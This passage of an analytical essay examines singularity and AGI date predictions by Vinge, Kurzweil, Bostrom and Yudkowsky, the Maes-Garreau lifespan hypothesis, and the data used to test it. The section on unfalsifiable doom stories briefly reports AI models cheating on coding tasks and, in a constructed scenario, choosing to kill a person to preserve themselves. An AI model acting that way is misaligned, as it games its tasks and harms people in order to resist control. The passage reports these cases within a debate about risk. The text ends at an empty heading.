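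In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), the interviewer John Ottinger asked Vinge whether he still expected the singularity within twenty to thirty years. Vinge replied that he would be surprised if 2030 arrived without one, unless a catastrophe such as a nuclear war came first. His date was earlier than the 2031 to 2041 range implied by the question, because he had kept a fixed year while Ottinger had repeated a number of years.

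Vinge gave almost the same answer in April 2018, in *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, a short interview for the consulting firm Roland Berger's magazine. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence, if it was possible at all, had not arrived by 2030, and that only a catastrophe that ended civilisation could prevent or postpone it. This ruled out ordinary delays, such as software taking twenty years longer to write, which are the most obvious way for him to be wrong. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe or a superhuman mind, a defender could still say that such minds are impossible and that Vinge's timing was never tested.

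He also gave a 2019 interview to Mark Pesce, host of the podcast *The Next Billion Seconds*, who describes it as one of Vinge's last. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* reported that Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, of complications from Parkinson's disease. He died more than six years before the end of his predicted range.

### What Kurzweil kept and what he changed

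Kurzweil forecast in a 1999 book that artificial intelligence would emerge in about 2029, according to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). In his 2005 book he kept that year and added 2045. He kept both years in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității. Ray Kurzweil spune că oamenii se vor contopi cu inteligența*.

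Kurzweil's description of 2045 changed. The billionfold figure in his 2005 book compared the computing capacity produced in one year with all human intelligence. In 2024 he told The Guardian that nanorobots would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and that "we" would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. This second figure seems to describe how much more intelligent people will become, so the two may not measure the same thing.

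If the billionfold and millionfold figures measure the same thing, Kurzweil's claim has shrunk by a factor of a thousand while its date has stayed at 2045. On the price curve in his 2005 book, computing power grows a thousandfold in the seven years or so before 2045. By that measure, a millionfold expansion would arrive in about 2038, so keeping the 2045 date amounts to a delay of about seven years.

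The 2024 book also gives nearer dates. Kurzweil expects increasingly realistic simulations of particular people by the end of the 2020s, made from the messages, photographs and videos they leave behind. He calls such a copy "You 2". In the 2030s he expects devices that connect brains directly to computers. La República reports that he also expects medicine in that decade to reach what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which treatments extend people's lives as fast as they age.

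Kurzweil's accuracy depends on which of his predictions one checks. In *Human extinction outlook*, a discussion on several futurist mailing lists, John Clark (2026) said Kurzweil had been too cautious about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. According to Clark, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that no computer would pass until 2029. Clark thought computers had clearly passed by 2023, and that machines could still be identified only because they were too smart, too fast, too knowledgeable and too polite.

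If Clark is right, the 1999 forecast came true six years early, the outcome sceptics least expected. But a strict judge who knows those giveaways might still fail the machines. In 2024 Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence, so he apparently expects more from the computers of that year than fluent conversation.

His forecast of cheap hardware was wrong in the opposite direction. By his own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power his curve predicted. That is roughly what the curve shows for late 2016, so the hardware was more than six years late. If it stays that far behind, $1,000 will buy his estimate of one brain's capacity in about 2029. In 2005 he had allowed six years between that point and human-level AI, and the delay has used up nearly all of them.

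The price of computing fell more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. This weakens his 2029 forecast only partly, because AI companies did not wait for $1,000 machines. They made up for the slower fall in prices by spending vastly more on computers and sharing the cost among millions of users. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, it will not have come about in the way he calculated.

### Where the dates stand in October 2026

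Three of these dates now fall within the next seven or so years:

| Writer | Date | What should have happened by then | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Computers match human intelligence | Kept the date in 2024 |
| Vinge | 2030 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Repeated the date in 2018 |
| Bostrom | 2033 | Superintelligence exists | Put it below 50 per cent in 2008 |
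| Kurzweil | 2045 | Humans and machines merge, and intelligence grows a millionfold | Kept the date in 2024 |

Some leading AI developers now give dates close to Kurzweil's. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 he thought it might arrive in about 2030 or sooner. He has since told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. One reason was progress in agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

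Hassabis is an expert on the technology, but he also runs a company that sells it. He acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. In April 2026 he had listed the problems that still needed solving. AI models did not keep learning from new experience as people do, they lost track of important details over long conversations, and they made basic logical mistakes even though they could solve hard mathematical problems and write sophisticated code.

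That ability to write code bears on Vinge's test from 2007. AI systems now write software alongside human engineers, although they still need supervision. So the symptom he expected to see in a world without a singularity is at least fading, seven years after his last interview with Pesce and four years before the end of his range.

Other forecasters have moved their dates later. Clark wrote in April that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, originally put the singularity in late 2027, but that its forecasters now expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because progress had been slower than they expected. Clark thought the revision came too early to take account of Anthropic's new model Mythos, which the company had decided not to release to the general public because of the security risks. Hassabis had moved his date earlier, and both forecasts ended up close to 2029.

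Russell Standish, a programmer who replied to Clark, was not persuaded. He thought AGI already existed but expected the singularity to take at least another decade, and perhaps two. He said the *AI 2027* dates would require three developments within two to four years. Self-improving AI would have to go from a few limited experiments to normal practice, a superhuman general intelligence would have to emerge, and AI would have to take over running companies such as the chip-makers Intel and TSMC. He also thought energy would be an obstacle, since these systems were very expensive to run.

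Clark answered that AIs were already building their successors. That could mean anything from a program that helps engineers write code to one that replaces them, and only the latter would start the runaway process that Good described in 1965. Much of the two men's disagreement is about definitions. Standish's singularity requires AI to control factories, while Vinge's requires only that somebody create a greater-than-human mind.

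Vinge's date therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to something better. Goertzel expects an AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. Adding that to Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 gives a date between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, just inside Vinge's range. With Standish's one or two decades, the date falls between 2036 and 2046. That would be too late for Vinge and for Bostrom's 2033, but Kurzweil's 2045 would still be possible.

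Bostrom has become more impressed by the pace of AI progress. "It's all happening now," he told The London Standard in 2025, and he thought the world was on track towards AGI. Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* that he also said he had mostly been speculating when he wrote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This suggests he might now put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 higher than he did in 2008, but he gave no figure in those remarks.

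Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when people *should* build it. The paper compares the decision to that of a patient who can have a risky operation now or wait for a safer one while the illness gets worse. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in the meantime people die whom a superintelligence might have saved. The best moment depends on how dangerous the technology is at the start, how quickly safety improves and how great the benefits would be.

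According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, the analysis mainly considers people who are already alive. Under some assumptions, the best strategy in the models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause before full deployment so that developers can work on safety.

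## Why did some writers stop giving dates?

Vinge and Kurzweil repeated the same years for decades. Yudkowsky stopped naming years and came to defend this as right because nobody could predict the date well. In 2006 he objected to overly detailed forecasts, and by 2021 he had rejected the whole method behind his early dates. He still let slip, more than once, roughly when he expected superintelligence.

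### Too many details

When Bob Seidensticker complained on SL4 about irresponsible predictions, Yudkowsky replied that building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when it would arrive. Seidensticker also asked about Kurzweil. Yudkowsky considered Kurzweil a serious and honest futurist but thought his book, published the year before, contained "far, far too many details to be true".

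He was applying a finding from psychology. People often judge two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, to 142 undergraduates, and 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group gave a higher probability to a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland.

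Yudkowsky pointed out that "someone will create AI" is more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". Each step that Kurzweil added made his story more persuasive but less likely to be true. The same reasoning applies to dates, since AI in 2029 is less probable than AI before 2040. But this is a reason to give a wide range, as Vinge did, rather than no date. Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't shown any particular detail to be wrong, and that one could make the same complaint about a physics textbook.

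He wrote that he learned of this research only in 2003 and then "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". This is a second reason he disavowed his early writing, besides changing his mind about the morality of superintelligence, and it applies directly to his forecasts.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, but gave no expected year. They thought it misguided to be 90 per cent confident either that it would arrive by then or that it would not. In October 2001 Yudkowsky had put 90 per cent of the probability between 2005 and 2020. Muehlhauser and Salamon's position was much easier to defend than his but also much harder to test, because they would not clearly have been wrong even if 2100 arrived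 without human-level AI.

### An imagined conversation with Moravec

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long dialogue, gives the full argument against setting dates. In its first part, Yudkowsky imagines himself talking to Moravec in 1988, with his adult habits of reasoning but no knowledge of what happened later. The imaginary Moravec estimates that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers will reach this speed by about 2010, so he concludes that strong AI will arrive around then. He isn't worried about errors in his estimate, because even a thousandfold error would move the date by only ten years.

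Yudkowsky accepts the hardware forecast and says it came true in 2008. The fastest machines had reached that speed earlier, and by late 2005 Blue Gene/L was more than 20 times faster. This helps his argument, because the computing power arrived ahead of schedule and strong AI did not follow.

He then explains that the date depends on three factors:

1. how much computing power is available in each year, which forecasters can plot on a graph and extend
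2. how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
3. how much computing power it takes to create AGI at any given level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

The computing power needed for AGI falls as knowledge grows, while the computing power available keeps rising. AGI becomes possible when the two meet. A forecaster can therefore be confident that they will meet without knowing when, and cannot work out the date from only one of the two trends.

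Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the available computing power doubles every 18 months and begins either a thousand times or a billion times short of what AGI requires. The number of years until the lines cross is then:

| Shortfall at the start | Requirement stays the same | Requirement halves every 3 years | Requirement halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15 | 10 | 6 |
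| 1 billion times | 45 | 30 | 18 |

Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, the estimate ranges from 6 to 45 years. The real uncertainty is larger, because knowledge doesn't grow at a steady rate and nobody knows how large the initial shortfall is.

Yudkowsky made the same point with a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. If this were true, people would know the danger was growing, but they still couldn't work out when the world would end because they wouldn't know today's minimum IQ.

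He also gave examples from history. People foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years beforehand, some still said they were fifty years away. In October 2019 someone could reasonably have expected a serious pandemic sooner or later, but not known that one would start in November. He concluded that people should plan for no more than two years' warning of AGI, and possibly less. However, his examples are not a random sample, because he left out technologies that arrived roughly when their developers planned. In some of those cases, the developers knew what remained to be done.

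### What this did to his own dates

Yudkowsky had used the method he was now attacking to set his own early dates, reaching 2025 from an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001, a spreadsheet comparison helped him bring that date forward. He repeated the comparison almost unchanged in 2021, but this time he drew no date from it and argued only that a machine could match a human mind with less computing power than the brain uses.

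Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, suggested that Yudkowsky acknowledge his own record. Yudkowsky reluctantly quoted his 1999 estimate of 2020 for a seed AI and "before 2015" for a war fought with nanotechnology, and mentioned his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt. He disliked the argument that because he had failed as a young man, nobody else could do better. He also thought his younger self had not been completely foolish, because for all anyone knew in 1999, a great effort might have produced AGI by 2005. He wrote that Moravec's estimate should have been "almost entirely irrelevant" to the question of when AGI would arrive, and that the correct answer was "I don't know".

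This partly answers Garfinkel, who wrote the following year that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his early misses into account. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky explains what was wrong with the dates for AI, but he quotes the nanotechnology forecast without discussing it and doesn't explain his belief that a small team could do the work in a few years.

### Newer estimates of the same kind

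Yudkowsky's real target was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, estimated how large an artificial neural network would have to be to match the brain, how many examples it would need for training, and how much computing power the training would take. She then extended the trend in computing costs and reached a median date of 2050, with a wide range on both sides. Yudkowsky noted that this was exactly thirty years away, which fit the pattern Platt had complained about.

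Yudkowsky saw Open Philanthropy's report as the latest in a series of forecasts based on computing power. Moravec had counted the operations one brain performs. In about 2006, someone on the internet had counted all the operations that evolution used to produce the human brain, and got about 10^43. Open Philanthropy counted the operations needed to train a network. Each forecaster thought they had corrected the previous one by choosing a better quantity, but Yudkowsky thought any such quantity was useless for timing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing computing power was just as uninformative, because the first AGI would use its operations in a completely different way from a brain.

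The comparison with watts goes too far. Engineers could always supply 20 watts, so a date based on energy would have been wrong from the start. Early computers, however, were too weak for many tasks that later ones performed. Carl Shulman, who commented on the dialogue, argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He thought this made computing power the largest source of change, and so the most useful one to forecast.

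Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, put numbers on a similar argument with chess. He compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have won that title with about 50 times less spending on computing, while modern hardware would have won it with far more than 1,000 times less. But he added that the old program could not reach the playing strength of 2015 on any realistic amount of computing power, and by that measure software mattered much more. Hardware explains a great deal of past progress, but a forecaster who extends the hardware trend still has to guess when someone will write the better program.

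Open Philanthropy's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, 2006 techniques with about 50 times as much computing power should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021, which he did not believe.

Several commenters also thought that Yudkowsky had misrepresented Moravec. Christiano read *Mind Children* as placing AI's transformative effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030. The writer gwern took the hardware date as the point when serious research could begin, since it takes time to turn computing power into working systems. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. On these readings, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec is much more confident than the real one, whose date for AI has not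 yet passed. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to anyone who treats a hardware date as a forecast of AGI, as he once did.

### Can anyone refute a warning without a date?

If no superhuman mind exists by the end of 2030, readers will know that Vinge's predicted dates were wrong. A warning that superintelligence will one day kill everyone sets no deadline, so it cannot be proved wrong in this way.

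Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a broader complaint about the book that Yudkowsky published that year with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). They were defending their AI company, Mechanize, against critics who said its work would destroy the world. They accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares did not need to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but argued that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligences will do and nothing testable about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cases of AI models cheating on coding tasks and, in a constructed scenario, choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves. Barnett and his colleagues replied that such behaviour was rare and looked human, while the theory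 predicted alien motives.

Yudkowsky replies that people can know an outcome without knowing its date. In 2021 he argued that AGI was predictable in this sense because researchers keep working on the problem and making progress, and the human brain shows that a solution exists.

An engineer might warn that a new dam will burst if its owners fill the reservoir, but give no date because she does not know when they will fill it. Ten years with an empty reservoir would not be evidence against her, but if the owners filled it and the dam held, she would be wrong. Her warning can therefore be tested without a date, as long as its condition is clear. She should also be able to tell the owners what to look for when the reservoir is half full, such as how far the wall will bend. Barnett and his colleagues were asking for this kind of early test, and a predicted year for superintelligence would not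 have satisfied them.

In 2008, Yudkowsky accepted a bet on a warning of this kind. The AI Alignment Forum's *Bets Registry* lists it among those to be "decided eventually". A commenter using the name Unknown paid him $10, and Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to Friendliness and the world does not end. Leaving interest aside, the bet made financial sense for him only if he put the chance of this outcome below 1 per cent. The bet has a clear losing condition but no deadline, and it can be settled only if someone takes the risk he warns about and the world survives.

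The engineer does need a date if she says the owners must act this year because they are about to fill the reservoir. If it then stays empty for ten years, that counts against her. In the same way, someone can believe that superintelligence would be fatal and see no reason to act now if they think it is five hundred years away. Yudkowsky wants people to act now, so he needs at least a rough view of when superintelligence could arrive.

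### The dates he still gave

In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that thinking about AGI dates was bad for people's mental health. But he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He also wrote that if developers built a world-ending AI by a method as inefficient as deep learning was then, it would probably happen before 2040, though he put three question marks after the year.

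Yudkowsky also explained why he would not move his estimate towards 2050 out of modesty. In the dialogue, a character named Humbali argues that anyone unsure of a short estimate should spread the probability over more years, which pushes the median later. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a median 50,000 years away. That spreads the probability even more widely, but it isn't modest, because it implies about 99 per cent confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make 2050 the default. It doesn't support an earlier date either, and Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his own earlier estimate.

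In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with a fixed deadline. Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet, paid him $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date. He paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended.

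The terms are weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return of 5.5 per cent a year, so Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. At a real rate of 2 per cent, $100 grows to about $129 by 2030. On money alone, Yudkowsky would gain only if he put the chance of doom above about 35 per cent. But he had another motive. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, half-jokingly hoping to exploit Caplan's luck.

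In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He added that when he imagined what he could get out of Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask. Someone who expected superintelligence in the 2080s would probably have asked for more than thirteen years, though the request isn't a forecast. Caplan later wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted one.

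In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares gave no year. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they write that "nobody knows right now" whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or very far off. They also see a strong chance that nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. According to the publisher's description of the book, there is a good chance that companies will build superintelligence within "years or decades", a range that includes almost every date in the earlier sections that has not yet passed.

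When the book came out, Good Morning America (2025) reported that Yudkowsky said major technology companies claimed superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Citing the companies' estimate made his warning more urgent without committing him to their date, so he will not have missed a forecast of his own if no superintelligence exists by September 2028.

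## Did the dates follow the writers' own lifespans?

Many of the people who set these dates hoped that a superintelligence would save them from death. Critics therefore suspected them of choosing years they expected to live to see.

### Kelly's Maes-Garreau Point

Kelly (2007) recounts in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would soon work out how to do this, so they only had to live until somebody built one. Maes gave a talk about it in Linz, Austria, in 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later described the talk in a book. As he recalled it, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and each had given the year he would turn seventy.

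Nobody can check this, because Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, collected predictions of the singularity and the birth dates of the people who made them, with a researcher's help. He also drew on the journalist Joel Garreau, who thought people tend to predict that any technology that looks achievable will arrive within their own lifetimes. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau Point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

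Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported. Her colleagues expected the technology to arrive just in time, when they were about seventy, while any date before death satisfies Kelly's law. A 20-year-old who expects to live to 80 could choose any year in the next sixty and still fit it. Kelly's own figures hardly support even this weak law. Half of his predictors expected to see the singularity, and he got that figure only by assuming that they would live to 100.

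Kelly thought people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so the future they picture tends to fall within their lifetimes. This explanation does not depend entirely on hope, so if he was right, people should also tend to expect events they dread within their lifetimes.

### The names in Kelly's table

Kelly published a table of names and dates without references, and commenters on the forum LessWrong attacked it. One wrote that the date was misleading, sometimes grossly, for every person he knew on the list.

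The table gives 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. In his 1997 paper, 2004 is the earliest year in which supercomputers might match the lower estimate of the brain's power, so the table probably presents a hardware date as a forecast. It gives 2005 for Yudkowsky, his old target date and the start of his range. The commenter compared this to hearing that between 100 and 500 people attended an event and reporting that 100 did. Yudkowsky had made the range by widening his real guess, 2008 to 2015, at both ends until any earlier or later date seemed unlikely. The table also gives Marvin Minsky a single year, 2070, although he had elsewhere put the wait at 5 to 500 years.

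Correcting the two younger men's dates would not strengthen or weaken Kelly's law. Yudkowsky turned 41 in 2020 and Bostrom will turn 60 in 2033, so both would still be well within their expected lifetimes. The people missing from the table matter more, and the same commenter named several, including Douglas Hofstadter and Martin Rees, who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths. He thought Kelly's search had missed people who did not use the word "singularity". He also pointed out that anyone who expects the event in more than a century has less reason to talk about it now.

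### The ages of five writers

The table below shows the same check for five of the main writers, using the year each first gave the date. Ages are by calendar year, and the assumed lifespan is 80 years.

| Writer | Year of statement | Age then | Date given | Years ahead | Age at that date | Years left until 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | 49 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | 61 to 86 | 31 |
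| Moravec | 1998 | 50 | 2040 | 42 | 92 | 30 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 51 | 2029 | 30 | 81 | 29 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 57 | 2045 | 40 | 97 | 23 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 24 | By 2033 | 36 | 60 | 56 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 17 | 2021 | 25 | 42 | 63 |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 22 | 2008 | 7 | 29 | 58 |

If Maes was right, each writer's date should fall near the end of his expected lifespan. Kurzweil's 2029 fits almost exactly. Vinge's range includes his eightieth year, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence. Moravec's date is twelve years too late to fit. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that in 2009 he still predicted only that AI would rival human intelligence well before 2050, the year he would turn 102.

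Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dates did not follow their lifespans. Each could expect to live roughly sixty more years and chose a much nearer date. AI Impacts says Yudkowsky made his estimate of 2021 in 1996. Even if it came from a later revision of his essay, he was no older than 21.

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were all born between 1944 and 1948, and all gave these dates at about fifty. At that age, a date thirty years away is also roughly a date just before one's death, so their predictions fit both Maes's suspicion and Platt's complaint that AI is always thirty years off. For the two younger men, the two ideas imply different dates, and their first predictions, 36 and 25 years ahead, fit Platt's complaint better.

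The result also depends on the assumed lifespan. If a match means a date within five years of the writer's expected death, only the midpoint of Vinge's range matches at Maes's seventy years, and only Kurzweil's 2029 matches at eighty. Two dates match at Kelly's hundred years, Kurzweil's 2045 and Moravec's 2050 for intelligence far beyond the human level. Adding I. J. Good, who would turn 84 in 2000, raises the matches at eighty years from one writer in five to two in six.

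Across the five first dates, using the midpoint of Vinge's range, the correlation between a writer's age and how many years ahead he set the date is about 0.2. It would be −1 if every writer had aimed at his eightieth birthday. But with five cases, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.9 could easily produce this figure. The result is evidence against the strictest version of Maes's claim, but almost no evidence for or against a mild tendency.

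### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covered many more cases. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Sotala worked for the Singularity Institute. Two of the Singularity Institute's researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Many, such as the argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies, contained no date. The remaining 95 gave a date for human-level AI or could be read as giving one.

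Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the predictor dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a final date. Under these rules, Vinge's 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year Vinge did not name. Using a single number makes the predictions comparable but discards what each writer said about his uncertainty.

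Armstrong and Sotala kept 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the predictor would die. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year, so zero meant that AI would arrive in the year the predictor was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, came within five years of zero, and they concluded that the Maes-Garreau law was wrong. At that rate, about one in five writers would match, which is the number found above for a lifespan of eighty.

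An earlier LessWrong post, *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012), gave 6 out of 37 (16 per cent) after Sotala had removed repeated predictions by the same person. He had also tested Kelly's weaker law, assuming that people would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27.

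The 37 differences Sotala listed cluster somewhat around the expected death, though he thought they looked evenly spread. Fourteen fall within ten years of it, compared with six in the 21 years before that band and five in the 21 years after. The median is two years after expected death. This looks like some support for Maes, but the same bulge would appear if many of the predictors were about fifty and said "thirty years" without thinking about death. When a reader asked how many dates would fall within people's lifetimes if ages and predictions were paired at random, he was told that the real figures looked roughly like the result of random pairing.

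Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that predictors always place AI a fixed number of years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range lets a predictor claim that his work will matter soon, and he will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Failed predictions might tend to be short-range only because longer-range ones have not had time to fail. Armstrong replied that no prediction in the database from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years ahead. In the early decades, people who doubted AI was coming soon tended to say it was impossible, which gave no date to record. Even so, 15 cases are few, and the authors called the clustering among experts "weak evidence". Among the five writers' first dates, only Yudkowsky's 2021 and the midpoint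 of Vinge's range were 16 to 25 years ahead.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had chosen a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and that the two groups' graphs were almost identical. They inferred that AI experts had no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive.

Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this comparison rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. She noticed that the published spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Eight of its columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions carried that label, the same as the number of experts in the paper.

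The label "expert" meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the predictor's own or somebody else's. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an expert could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared at least once in both groups. Grace also found Goertzel, an AI researcher, among the non-experts.

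Armstrong then sorted the predictions again into four groups:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups no longer look alike. People who were trying to build a general AI, or who wrote about the future for a living, expected it much sooner than outsiders did.

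In October 2017 the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, added a warning to the paper. In *Revisions*, a list of changes to its publications, MIRI says that the original findings "were based on a dataset error". That is too broad, because the lifespan test used people's ages, not the misread column, and the clustering remains when the two groups are combined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still reports both findings: that there is no support for the lifespan law, and that many predictions are for 15 to 25 years ahead.

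### The second look at the data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Grace's group also cleaned the database. They removed survey results, duplicates, predictions that did not concern general AI, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. They added some missing predictions and ended up with 65. They also thought Armstrong's single "median" year could mislead. Under his rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might be dated fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same. They replaced the median with the years in which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, or less likely than not, to exist.

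In the cleaned data, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. This is a better test than counting near misses, because if people fitted their predictions to their own lifespans, older people would predict shorter waits and the correlation would be clearly negative. A habit of saying "thirty years" at any age would produce no correlation, which matches the data.

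The predicted wait also changed little over time. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar spreads, although most were made within twenty years of one another. But the six earliest, made before 1980, all had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that respondents to a larger early survey were not unusually optimistic.

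Human-level AI may be the wrong event for testing the law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, whereas copying a mind into a computer or a singularity might. The law could therefore fail for the 65 predictions and still hold for the events that Maes and Kelly asked about. Their evidence is a lost dataset and an unreliable table, so this possibility has very little support.

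### Fehlinger counts his years

In the January 2001 thread, a reader named Fehlinger openly did what Maes suspected her colleagues of doing when he compared each of Yudkowsky's dates with his own age. In 2035 he would be 83, which would be "a stretch", though he was in fairly good health apart from a touch of arthritis. He found 2025 more comfortable for a baby boomer. By 2008 he would not yet have retired or paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still ran to 2020.

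Fehlinger wrote that Yudkowsky's web pages had excited him because they made the singularity seem possible within his lifetime, with a bit of luck. Some of what he had read or heard before put the replacement of humans a thousand or a million years away, but Moravec's *Mind Children* had already delighted him by predicting human-level machines within fifty years. He opened his message by greeting the earlier date with "Hooray!" He did not believe it, but said he would love to be surprised.

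So his hopes affected which forecasts he cared about, but did not make him accept the one that suited him best. Yudkowsky also measured dates by his own life when he asked whether he would ever draw a state pension. At 21, he was so far from retirement that the question was compatible with almost any date before the 2040s.

### Three explanations

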